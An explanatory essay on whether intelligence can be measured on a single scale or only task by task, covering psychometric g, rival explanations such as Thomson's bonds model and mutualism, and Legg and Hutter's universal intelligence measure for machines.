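# Can intelligence be measured on a single scale, or only task by task?

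## What a single scale of intelligence would have to do

Intelligence broadly means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. People usually talk as if it came in amounts: one child is smarter than another, an ape is smarter than a frog, this year's computer program is smarter than last year's. Mass works this way. Given any two objects, however different, either one has more mass or their masses are equal. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have all tried to compare intelligence within their own fields, but they disagree about whether one scale could work across all of them, partly because they don't all mean the same thing by "intelligence".

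People who agree on how a chess program plays can still disagree about how intelligent it is, because they define intelligence differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, follow the computer scientist François Chollet in separating two conceptions that AI researchers have moved between. A program that beats every human at chess has a great deal of intelligence if intelligence is success at a task, but almost none if it is adaptability across tasks and surroundings, because the program can only handle chess positions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. By that definition, the program is intelligent, but very narrowly. The technology writer Loukides (2022), in *The Problem with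 Intelligence*, would drop the search for a shared definition, because he thinks intelligence is always specific to an application. People can discuss the intelligence of a chess engine that beats the average player, he argues, even though a commercial engine that played no better would be an embarrassment.

### Three claims inside "Anna is smarter than Ben"

Someone who says that Anna is smarter than Ben may be summarising test results. On this reading, Anna and Ben belong to a population of people who have all taken a set of tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so one number per person describes the differences fairly well, and Anna's number is higher than Ben's. This is the summary claim.

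Or the speaker may be explaining why Anna does better, by saying that she has more of a single capacity. This capacity claim is about what goes on inside a person, and it would be true or false of Anna even if nobody else existed.

The most ambitious claim the speaker could be making is that Anna and Ben both have places in a single ranking of all minds, including octopuses and chess programs. A single scale in the full sense would give each agent one number, with a higher number meaning more intelligent whatever the task. Such a scale is possible only if this ranking claim is true.

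The summary does not guarantee the other two, although people easily infer them from it. Most of this field's technical terms exist to identify where that inference fails.

### What kind of number it is

Intelligence is a construct, a property that researchers infer from several observations rather than observe directly. Physical fitness is also a construct, which a doctor might infer from a patient's resting pulse, running time and number of push-ups. Constructs are legitimate, but the numbers attached to them need some care.

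The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by what one may do to the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as places in a race, where the runner in second place may have finished a second or an hour behind the winner. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals. An interval scale also has equal steps. In Celsius, going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Only a ratio scale, such as mass or length, has a real zero and allows one to say "twice as much".

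Stevens thought that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales, which they try to make approximate interval scales, and that they have no need to define zero intelligence. The comparison with mass is therefore too strong. "Twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning on such a scale, and even "the gap between Anna and Ben is as large as the gap between Ben and Carl" is doubtful. Statisticians have long disputed Stevens's classification of scales, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to guide data analysis. Even so, the size of the gaps can't be inferred from an order alone.

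Test makers set the population's average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. A score of 115 therefore means that a person stands one standard deviation above the population average. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) argues that it means nothing more than that. Examining the person's brain or timing their nerve fibres would not settle whether their IQ is "really" 115. Because IQ depends on how other people perform, a person's IQ would fall if the rest of the population improved while they answered the same number of questions correctly.

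### From correlation to cause

The summary claim depends on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements go together. Height and weight correlate positively, which means that taller people tend to weigh more, though there are many exceptions. A correlation across people describes how they differ from one another, and it may not hold within any one person.

In the chapter *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Borsboom et al. (2009) give a hypothetical example in which drinking coffee makes every person more neurotic, but the people who drink the most coffee are calmer to begin with. Coffee drinking is then associated with low neuroticism across the population, even though it raises neuroticism within each person. A researcher who measured everybody only once would find only the population-level association.

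The same gap exists in statistical models of ability. The chapter describes a simulation in which Molenaar and colleagues created artificial people whose results over time were driven by different numbers of underlying variables, from one to four. The researchers then analysed the differences between these people, as a psychologist would with one round of test scores, and found that a single variable was enough to fit them. A good one-variable fit across people is therefore compatible with almost any arrangement inside them, so it isn't evidence for any particular one. The simulation does not show that real human minds differ this much in structure.

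Visitors from another planet who surveyed all the cars on Earth might find that "sportiness" sums up many of the differences between them. Sporty cars differ mechanically from the others, for example by having more cylinders, but a visitor who took one apart would find a fuel system, a cooling system and a transmission, and no part that is its sportiness. Intelligence could likewise describe differences between people without being a property of each person. It could also be like height, which is both. A person who grows can reach the higher shelf for the same reason that a taller person can. Borsboom and his co-authors doubt that intelligence resembles height in this way, but they think the question calls for research on individuals, because test scores from a population cannot answer it.

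Weinberger objects that this separation is too neat. He argues that if differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores, then intervening on intelligence must change the scores of at least some individuals, so the summary implies the capacity claim after all. Borsboom replies that a person's relative position can change because that person changes or because others do. Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he came first. He would not have worn it had he come second, which could have happened if he had ridden more slowly or if he had ridden exactly the same race while someone else rode faster. Coming first caused him to wear the jersey in a legitimate sense, but that sense doesn't identify anything inside him as the cause.

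The reply seems logically right, although Borsboom does not much like what it implies for psychology. He grants that a search for "genes for intelligence" hardly makes sense if intelligence is only a position relative to other people. Researchers who run such searches assume a capacity within each person, and they need separate evidence for it from measurements of the same people over time, interventions, or an account of how people solve the problems. Birney and Beckmann, in a review of intelligence research, likewise hold that comparisons between people will give a limited account until they are combined with theories of what happens within a person.

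### Whether the test measures it, and in whom

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property its makers say it measures. A bathroom scale is a good measure of weight but a poor measure of health, however consistent its readings. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea, gives the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. No single correlation can decide between these interpretations. But suppose the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with how badly people think under painful electric shocks, and do not correlate with vocational aims or social class. Those results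 would support the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one.

Validation of this kind can overturn the standard it started from. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed roughly with what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, physicists found a theory that explained why mercury expands, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl saw a parallel in Alfred Binet's early intelligence test, which won acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, a psychologist faced with a child who had an IQ of 135 and three teachers who called him stupid would side with the test. The parallel is incomplete because physicists had an account of what temperature is, and it is disputed whether psychologists have anything similar for intelligence. That question matters even more under the stricter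 definition that Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh propose in *Validity and Truth*, where a test is valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. If there is no single attribute for an intelligence test to measure, useful predictions will not make the test valid.

Scores from two groups can be compared only if the test measures the same thing in the same way in both, a condition called measurement invariance. If native English speakers and people who began learning English last month take an arithmetic test written out in English, the native speakers' marks will mostly reflect their arithmetic, while the newcomers' marks will also reflect their English. A native speaker and a newcomer who calculate equally well can therefore get different marks.

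The ranking claim is harder to support here, because the groups it needs to compare are far less alike than these. Current language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this puts them at a human level of general intelligence. In people, solving such puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, but that correlation was found in one species and need not hold elsewhere. Loukides starts instead from an animal's ability. A language model asked about soaring on air currents will probably give a good answer, full of aerodynamics, but he doubts that the answer has anything to do with an eagle's understanding of flight. An order of all minds may still exist, but a bird's or a program's score on a human test is weak evidence of where it would stand in that order.

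### Adding the scores up

Even with perfect tests, someone has to combine the results. Suppose three agents take a test of arithmetic and a test of maze-solving, each marked out of 100.

| Agent | Arithmetic | Mazes | Average, equal weights | Average, mazes counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 90 | 55 | 72.5 |
| Program | 100 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Third agent | 10 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

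The weighting is how much each test counts towards the total. With equal weights, the program is ahead, 70 to 55. If mazes count three times as much as arithmetic, the person is ahead, 72.5 to 55. The two tie when mazes count 1.6 times as much as arithmetic, and nothing in the scores shows whether the right weight is higher or lower than that.

The person and the program both beat the third agent at arithmetic and at mazes, so it comes last under every weighting. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Dominance also requires only ordinal scales, which give the order of the scores but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the examiners decide that the hardest arithmetic questions deserved fewer marks, and the program's score falls from 100 to 60 while the other two arithmetic scores stay the same. The order on each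 test is unchanged, but with equal weights the person now leads the program, 55 to 50. The third agent is still last. Dominance does depend on the list of tasks, however, and if we added a single task at which the third agent beats the other two, they would no longer dominate it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale mainly because it depends on a choice of weights. Someone could list every type of task, assign each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but a different and equally plausible list could give a very different number. A more elaborate formula, such as one that heavily penalizes incompetence at anything important, would require more such choices.

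If agents who do well at one task nearly always do well at the others, most reasonable weightings will put them in nearly the same order, so the choice of weights hardly matters. This is why correlations between tests are so important to the argument, and why it matters which population they were measured in. A purpose can also settle the weights. An employer who wants a bookkeeper has good reason to count arithmetic and ignore mazes, but the resulting ranking only measures how well people would do as bookkeepers.

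There are three views on these problems. The first is that human test scores reveal a single general ability, and its supporters have to show that a summary of scores reflects a real capacity. The second is that a single measure can be defined for any agent, and its supporters have to justify the weights they give to different tasks. The third, the task-relative view, is that an agent is more or less intelligent only with respect to a stated set of tasks and environments, and its supporters have to explain why abilities are correlated as often as they are. Supporters of the three views disagree about whether good performance has a single cause, whether there is any weighting that everyone should accept, and whether a test can measure the same thing in very different minds.

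## The view that human test scores reveal one general ability

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman asked whether the various abilities that people call intelligence have anything in common. He tested how small a difference 24 children from a Berkshire village school could detect between two pitches, two shades of grey or two weights. He then compared the results with ratings of how clever the children were in school and how much common sense they showed outside it. At a preparatory school for Harrow, an exclusive private school, 33 boys completed the pitch test, and Spearman also had examination results and a ranking of musical ability. Six of the measures from that school correlated as follows.

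| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Boys who did well in Latin and Greek tended to be better even at telling two tones apart. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively across people. Spearman's sample was tiny, and his pitch figures leave out boys who had no music lessons (with them included, pitch and Classics correlate 0.60). But later researchers found the same pattern with so many tests and samples that *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* counts it among the most replicated findings in psychology. Some researchers have also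 looked for it in animals and AI systems.

### From a table of correlations to one factor

We can combine each boy's six measures into one number by converting each measure to standard deviations above or below the average, so that all six use the same units, and adding them up. To calculate a measure's correlation with this total, we add up its row of correlations in the table, counting 1 for its correlation with itself, and divide by the square root of the sum of the whole table. The Classics row adds up to 4.60 and the whole table to 24.42, so Classics correlates 0.93 with the total, while Music correlates only 0.73.

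Next we weight each measure by its correlation with the total, so that Classics counts more than music, and calculate a new total. After a few rounds the weights stop changing. The result is the first principal component, the weighted total whose squared correlations with the six measures have the highest possible average. These correlations are called loadings, and in Spearman's table they are 0.94 for Classics, 0.89 for French, 0.84 for English, 0.80 for maths, 0.74 for pitch and 0.72 for music. Their squares average 0.68, so the component accounts for 68% of the variance, or differences between boys, across all six measures. If the measures were unrelated, it would account for one sixth, or 17%.

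Spearman's factor analysis adds the assumption that each score is the sum of a general part, which all the tests share, and a part specific to that test. If that is right, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings on the general factor, g. The correlations in every row of his table should then fall off in the same order, and they very nearly do. Spearman thought this pattern was far too regular to be chance.

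He also corrected his correlations for errors of measurement. In the village school, intelligence and sensory discrimination correlated only 0.38 on average, but the intelligence ratings correlated only 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests only 0.25. Dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 gave a "true" correlation of about 1, so he concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination were the same thing. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00. The method works in principle, but it is unstable with so few children. Some of his corrected values exceeded 1, the maximum for a correlation. He wrote that the theory needed "a much vaster corroborative basis".

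In modern test batteries, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A share this large is not enough to establish a single ability, because personality measures show a similar pattern. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites work by Ree and colleagues in which the dominant factor accounted for 41 to 64% of the variance in measures of cognitive ability and 40 to 50% in measures of personality, yet hardly anyone concludes that personality is a single trait that people have more or less of. Defenders of g therefore also need to show that it stays the same when the tests change, or that it explains something outside the tests.

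### The same factor from different tests

In *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged the abilities he found in three levels. At the bottom are over 70 narrow abilities, such as verbal reasoning and short-term memory. These cluster into broad abilities, of which *Giftedness* counts eight, including fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so Carroll could factor-analyse them again, and he put g at the top.

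The hierarchy is well known but not fully settled. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of the same data with newer methods and found that Carroll had probably extracted too many broad factors. Most of them added little once g was known, which favours g. All of this work is limited by where its data came from. The countries listed in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* are mostly rich and Western, and South Africa is the only one in sub-Saharan Africa.

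The psychologist John Horn compared Carroll's survey to Mendeleev's periodic table but rejected its top level, the general factor. He thought this factor was a mixture of distinct abilities, so a different battery of tests would produce a different mixture. Floyd (2013) explains that this is a practical worry because a test for children typically has room for no more than ten tasks, and publishers choose different ones. Carroll conceded that the lower-level abilities in a data set "colour" the general factor extracted from it.

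Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested Horn's claim in *Just one g*. Over a week of assessments, 436 adults from a study of twins raised apart, including some of the twins' spouses and relatives, took 42 tests from three batteries. Different teams had built the batteries on different ideas about what matters. One leaned towards inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another towards non-verbal reasoning and patterns, and the third was the Wechsler scale for adults. Johnson and colleagues extracted a g factor from each battery and found that the three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. These correlations are between underlying factors, which the statistical model estimates with measurement error removed, so raw totals would agree less well.

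Three teams arrived at the same factor, which would be unlikely if it were an arbitrary mixture. This is probably the best single result in favour of g. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated it with five batteries, although the factor from one battery, which consisted of only four similar matrix puzzles, matched the others less closely. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) treated the original result as evidence against Horn's view.

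There can be more to ability than g. In the 2004 data, a test of reading family trees loaded 0.85 on g, while a test of tracing paths through a grid of dots loaded only 0.31. On average, g accounted for about 38% of the variance in scores across all 42 tests. Johnson and colleagues warned against treating the remainder as noise, because tests in different batteries also measured some of the same narrower abilities, such as memory span and facility with numbers.

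### Predicting school and work

Test scores are also fairly stable, and they predict school results. About half of the variance in test scores at age 11 is still present at about age 80, according to The Psychologist. Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found that g at age 11 correlated 0.81 with a general factor in their national examination results at 16. Such a high correlation suggests that intelligence tests and school examinations may measure much the same thing. In two American samples of 2,520 and 4,969 children and adolescents, Kaufman (2012) found that the general factor in cognitive tests correlated 0.83 on average with the general factor in tests of reading, writing and maths, so the two are close but not identical. Ordinary school grades correlate less with intelligence because they also depend on effort and on who does the marking. A meta-analysis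 by Roth and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.54 after corrections.

Researchers disagree more sharply about how well test scores predict job performance. For two decades the standard estimate of the correlation was 0.51, from a review by Schmidt and Hunter (1998). Much of that number comes from statistical correction. A firm that hires only high scorers can measure performance only among people whose scores vary little, which lowers the correlation. Researchers therefore scale it up to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier reviewers had scaled up results from many studies in which this effect was slight, and they put the correlation at 0.31. Oh, Le and Roth have since defended the older corrections. A correlation of 0.51 would mean that test scores account for 26% of the variance in performance, while 0.31 would mean about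 10%.

Even the lower figure is useful to an employer with many applicants. But predictive success is weak evidence that g is one thing. Doctors predict heart attacks from a score that combines age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and they don't regard that score as a measure of a single property of the body.

### Thomson's six tests

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, realised as early as 1914 that the correlations did not require a general ability. His alternative assumes that the mind contains many small independent elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on some of them. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived this model.

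Call the number of elements N. People differ on each element, with a variance of 1, and knowing how someone stands on one element tells us nothing about the others. A person's score on a test is the sum of the elements the test uses. If test A uses a random fraction p of the elements, its scores have a variance of pN. Test B uses a random fraction q, so its variance is qN. By chance, B will also pick up a fraction q of the elements that A uses, which means that the two tests share about pqN elements. Only the shared elements make the scores go up and down together, so the covariance of the two tests is pqN. To get the correlation, we divide the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances:

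r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

If two tests each use 500 of 1,000 elements, they share about 250, and their correlation is 250 / 500 = 0.5.

With six such tests, the correlation between any two is 0.5, so each row of the correlation table adds up to 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. Because the rows have equal sums, the first component weights the tests equally and accounts for 3.5 / 6, or 58%, of the variance. This is near the top of the range that psychologists report for g, although the calculation includes no general ability.

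Thomson's elements would also produce the regular order in Spearman's table. The correlation √(pq) equals √p × √q, a number that belongs to one test multiplied by a number that belongs to the other. Spearman's single factor requires the same pattern, with √p as the loading. Thomson's elements would also produce the result of Johnson and colleagues if all three batteries drew at random on the same pool of elements. Tests from different batteries would then correlate by the same formula as tests from the same battery, and the three general factors would coincide.

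*Measuring mental capacity* also concludes from a formal comparison that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, yet imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. In a one-factor model, a person's general level fixes the expected score on every test, whereas Thomson's many elements allow any profile of expected scores. The notes in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* tentatively suggest that this difference could be used to tell the models apart, though noise in real scores makes this uncertain. Positive correlations do not require thousands of elements either. In *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, McFarland produced them without a single g by simulating people with several independent abilities that each helped on the tests.

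In defense of g, Tredoux (2025) argues in *A gaggle of g's* that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and that Thomson disavowed it as a description of how the mind physically works. Both points may be right, but Thomson's derivation still shows that positive correlations can arise without a general ability. He needed to show only that this was possible, so the model doesn't have to be true.

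The other reply is more damaging. If tests correlate because they share elements, a very simple test should use few elements and correlate weakly with everything else. But in Spearman's table the pitch test correlates 0.66 with Classics. By Thomson's formula, pq must then be about 0.44, so telling two tones apart would use at least 44% of the elements even if Classics used all of them. Eysenck (1987) applied findings on reaction time, another very simple task, to the same theory. A supporter of Thomson could answer that the pitch test kept a class of boys listening for up to an hour, and so measured concentration as well as hearing. That seems to me a plausible explanation of one school's results only if most tests also require concentration.

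 Once that is granted, the elements are no longer equal, and some of them are at work nearly everywhere.

### Process overlap

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) built their process overlap theory on this idea. Solving a puzzle about rotated shapes requires spatial skills, and completing a verbal analogy requires verbal ones, but both also require executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that, in this theory, tests draw on these general processes more often than on specific ones, whereas in Thomson's model a test was equally likely to draw on any element.

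Kovacs and Conway also dropped the assumption that the elements add up. Someone who loses track of a problem will fail it, however good their spatial skills are, so a weak executive process is a bottleneck. Suppose Anna gets through the executive part of a problem 90% of the time and Ben 50%, and both get through the spatial or verbal part 90% of the time. If a correct answer takes both parts, Anna solves 81% of the problems on each test and Ben solves 45%. Anna scores higher on both tests even though her spatial and verbal skills are no better than his.

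On this theory, g results from people's test performance rather than causing it. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls such a variable formative, whereas a reflective variable stands for a real attribute that produces the scores. One might object that a bottleneck shared by all tests is itself a general ability. Kovacs and Conway can reply that there are several executive processes, that different tests use different combinations of them, and that none of them is g.

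An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* fits the theory. Occupying people's executive control lowered their scores on a hard matrix-reasoning test, while occupying their short-term storage for sounds or images did not. But a defender of g could accept this result by identifying g with executive control. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed* poses a bigger problem for Kovacs and Conway. Different executive tasks did share a common factor, but it reflected only how fast people take in information in any task. If so, the processes meant to replace a single general property may depend on one.

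### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson, Kovacs and Conway all explain the correlations by what tests have in common. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) explains them by how children develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, which improves her reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. The researchers call this mutualism, a term they took from ecology along with their equations, where it describes species that benefit each other.

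In the model each ability grows towards a limit of its own, which depends on a person's genes and surroundings, and the other abilities push it higher. When growth has finished, the level x of an ability is its own limit K plus a contribution from every other ability:

x₁ = K₁ + m₁₂x₂ + m₁₃x₃ + …

Here m₁₂ is how strongly the second ability helps the first. Suppose the only two abilities are vocabulary and reasoning, and each adds 0.2 times its own level to the other. Anna has a limit of 10 for both and ends up at 12.5 for both. Ben also has a limit of 10 for vocabulary, but only 5 for reasoning, and he ends up at about 11.5 and 7.3. His vocabulary is smaller than Anna's only because his reasoning added less to it.

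Across many people, this makes abilities correlate even if their limits are unrelated. If six abilities have equally variable limits and each pair helps each other with a strength of 0.1, every correlation is 0.39 and the first component explains 49% of the variance. Like Thomson's model, this calculation includes no general ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that if psychologists could build perfectly pure tests, Thomson's correlations would disappear, because they are an artifact of overlapping tests. The correlations in the mutualism model would remain, because the abilities themselves helped each other grow.

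The model assumes that the limits are unrelated. If the same genes or childhood illnesses affect all of them, the abilities have a common cause after all, and mutualism only adds to its effect. There is some direct evidence that abilities improve one another, though. Kievit and colleagues (2017) twice tested 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those with better vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary.

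### Gould's charge and Gardner's list

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1981), in *The Mismeasure of Man*, accused Spearman and his successors of reification, which means mistaking an abstraction for a thing. He argued that positive correlations always yield a first component, whether or not it represents anything real. Gould's age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle had all gone up over the same years, so they would also yield a strong first component. Spearman had left himself open to this criticism. In 1904 he had left undecided what the general function was, but he later came to think of it as "mental energy", as *Essence of g* in Science News recounts.

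Gould's more technical argument was that the general factor depends on how a researcher chooses to describe the correlations between tests. If two verbal tests and two spatial tests correlate 0.7 within each pair and 0.4 across the pairs, a researcher can describe these correlations with one general factor and a second factor that contrasts verbal with spatial ability. The researcher could also use a verbal factor and a spatial factor, as the American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred to, and the data fit both descriptions equally well.

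Defenders reply that the general factor reappears at a higher level. In this example, the verbal and spatial factors correlate at 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, which also needs explaining. Carroll's hierarchy puts g above such factors to account for their correlation. Defenders also reply to the turtle example that Gould's quantities were correlated because they all changed over time, whereas people who take the same tests in the same week don't differ for that reason. Both replies show that there is something to explain, which Gould need not have denied, but they don't show that the explanation is a single capacity.

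McGrew, who worked with Carroll shortly before Carroll died, distinguishes psychometric g from theoretical g in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023). Psychometric g is the factor that comes out of the analysis, and theoretical g is whatever brain mechanism produces that factor, which nobody has identified yet. The summary claim about Anna and Ben depends only on psychometric g, but the capacity claim requires theoretical g. Carroll thought that g might well reflect something biological, but he also wrote that it could be "merely a mathematical artifact". Gould's charge therefore applies to anyone who treats a factor as proof of a mechanism, which Carroll did not do.

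Howard Gardner also rejected the summary. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He based the list less on test scores than on evidence that a person can lack some abilities and still have others. For example, brain damage can destroy a person's speech but leave their musical ability intact, and some people are brilliant at one thing and disabled in most others.

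The usual reply to Gardner is that his intelligences correlate. Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006) gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences on his later list and found a large general factor. The linguistic, logical and spatial tests loaded on it substantially, and the bodily ones much less. Gardner objected that such tests mostly require language and logic, whatever they are meant to measure. That may be true of some of them, but it makes his theory difficult to test until someone builds better ones. The exceptional individuals he cites are weaker evidence against g than they seem. Spearman noticed that the best musician in the preparatory school was far from the top intellectually, but he did not think such cases contradicted the correlation. Gardner's theory is better supported where the correlations are low, as with bodily skill, but many psychologists would call that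 a talent and not an intelligence, and to that extent the two sides disagree only about what the word "intelligence" means.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Since test scores from a single occasion fit all of these theories, researchers have looked elsewhere.

Genetics seemed promising because a single capacity might have its own genetic basis. Test performance is substantially heritable, and more so in adulthood than in childhood, according to The Psychologist. De la Fuente and colleagues (2021) analysed DNA data on seven cognitive tests from UK Biobank, a very large health study, and found that one genetic factor accounted for about 58% of the genetic variance in them. Many genes therefore affect many abilities, but this could happen without a single capacity. A gene that alters nerve cells throughout the brain would affect many of Thomson's elements at once, and under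 mutualism a gene that improves one ability also improves the others. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area* reports that the genetic overlap between g and brain structure varies across the cortex. This fits poorly with a capacity that depends equally on the whole brain, although few defenders of g believe in one.

Brain injuries show that a person can lose one ability and keep others. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new lasting memories after an operation in 1953, yet he scored 112 on an IQ test two years later. Other injuries have wider effects. Gläscher and colleagues (2010) mapped the damage in 241 patients and found that low g was associated with damage to a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes and the fibres that connect them. If g were simply the sum of elements scattered across the brain, the amount of damage should matter more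 than its location. The finding is therefore evidence against the simplest version of Thomson's model, but it doesn't show whether the network supports a general capacity or a set of executive processes.

Training offers a more direct test, because researchers can change one ability and see what happens to the rest. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 145 comparisons from studies of working memory training. People improved on tasks like the ones they had practised, but the review found no convincing evidence that they got better at reasoning or school subjects. If working memory limited performance on all these tasks, improving it should have helped with all of them. Perhaps the training only taught people tricks for particular tasks and didn't improve working memory itself. Even if it did improve working memory, the mutualism model allows for weak transfer. In the example with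 six abilities, raising the limit of one raises each of the others by only about a sixth as much, and only after they have had time to grow.

Schooling is a longer and stronger intervention, and it raises IQ scores. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) used the records of 1,091 Scots who had taken tests at age 11 and again at about 70. The data best fit a model in which additional education improved particular skills directly, without raising g. This supports distinguishing g from a total score, since a higher IQ may not reflect a higher g.

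If one capacity drives all the others, a child who improves a lot in one ability should improve in the rest during the same period. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, tested 425 Greek children and adolescents aged about 4 to 17 twice, a year apart, on attention, memory, reasoning and other abilities. On average, scores for different abilities correlated 0.54 across children, but the changes over the year correlated only 0.15. Much of the 0.54 correlation arises because older children do better at everything. With age and gender taken into account, the scores correlated about 0.16 and the changes about 0.06.

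Some of the gap is probably an artifact, because the measured changes in working memory and spatial reasoning were very unreliable, and unreliable measures correlate weakly with everything. But two other groups in the same project showed a similar pattern. Among children whom Demetriou and colleagues tested three times, those who improved across many abilities in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second. And when 5- to 7-year-olds had 30 sessions of attention training, the trained skills rose and fell together within a child much less than they correlated across children. These results are hard to explain if a single capacity raises every ability at once. They are easier to explain with mutualism, because abilities can help each other weakly and slowly. But mutualism also requires growth in one ability to eventually lead to growth in the others, and two or three yearly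 measurements are too few to track that for long.

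## The view that one measure can cover every kind of agent

IQ compares a person with other people, so it has no obvious meaning for a machine. We could compare machines with one another instead, but the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average would keep changing as technology improved. They wanted an absolute measure, which would give an agent the same score regardless of which other agents existed. They looked for what existing definitions of intelligence had in common, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

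### From a coin game to a formula

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Suppose a machine tosses two coins each turn, and a player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads, earning a dollar for each correct guess. The player is the agent, the machine is the environment and the guess is the action. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

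The measure uses rewards instead of instructions because many agents can't understand instructions. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason. Almost any task can be set up this way, including chess, where the agent gets a reward for winning.

An agent's success also depends on how long we watch it. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. The first leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter did not want to fix how much later rewards should count, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however many turns there are. Each environment then spreads its rewards over time in its own way. The measure can still favor quick or patient agents, depending on which environments count for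 most.

The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that keep within the limit on rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. A program that prints a trillion zeros can be very short because it only has to repeat one instruction, whereas one that prints a trillion random digits has to contain more or less all of them. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and at 20 bits the weight is about one in a million.

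The weights must be unequal, because E is infinite and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. The unequal weights are also Legg and Hutter's answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages over all problems counted equally. They based the weights on simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests already reward this preference. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is scored as correct, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

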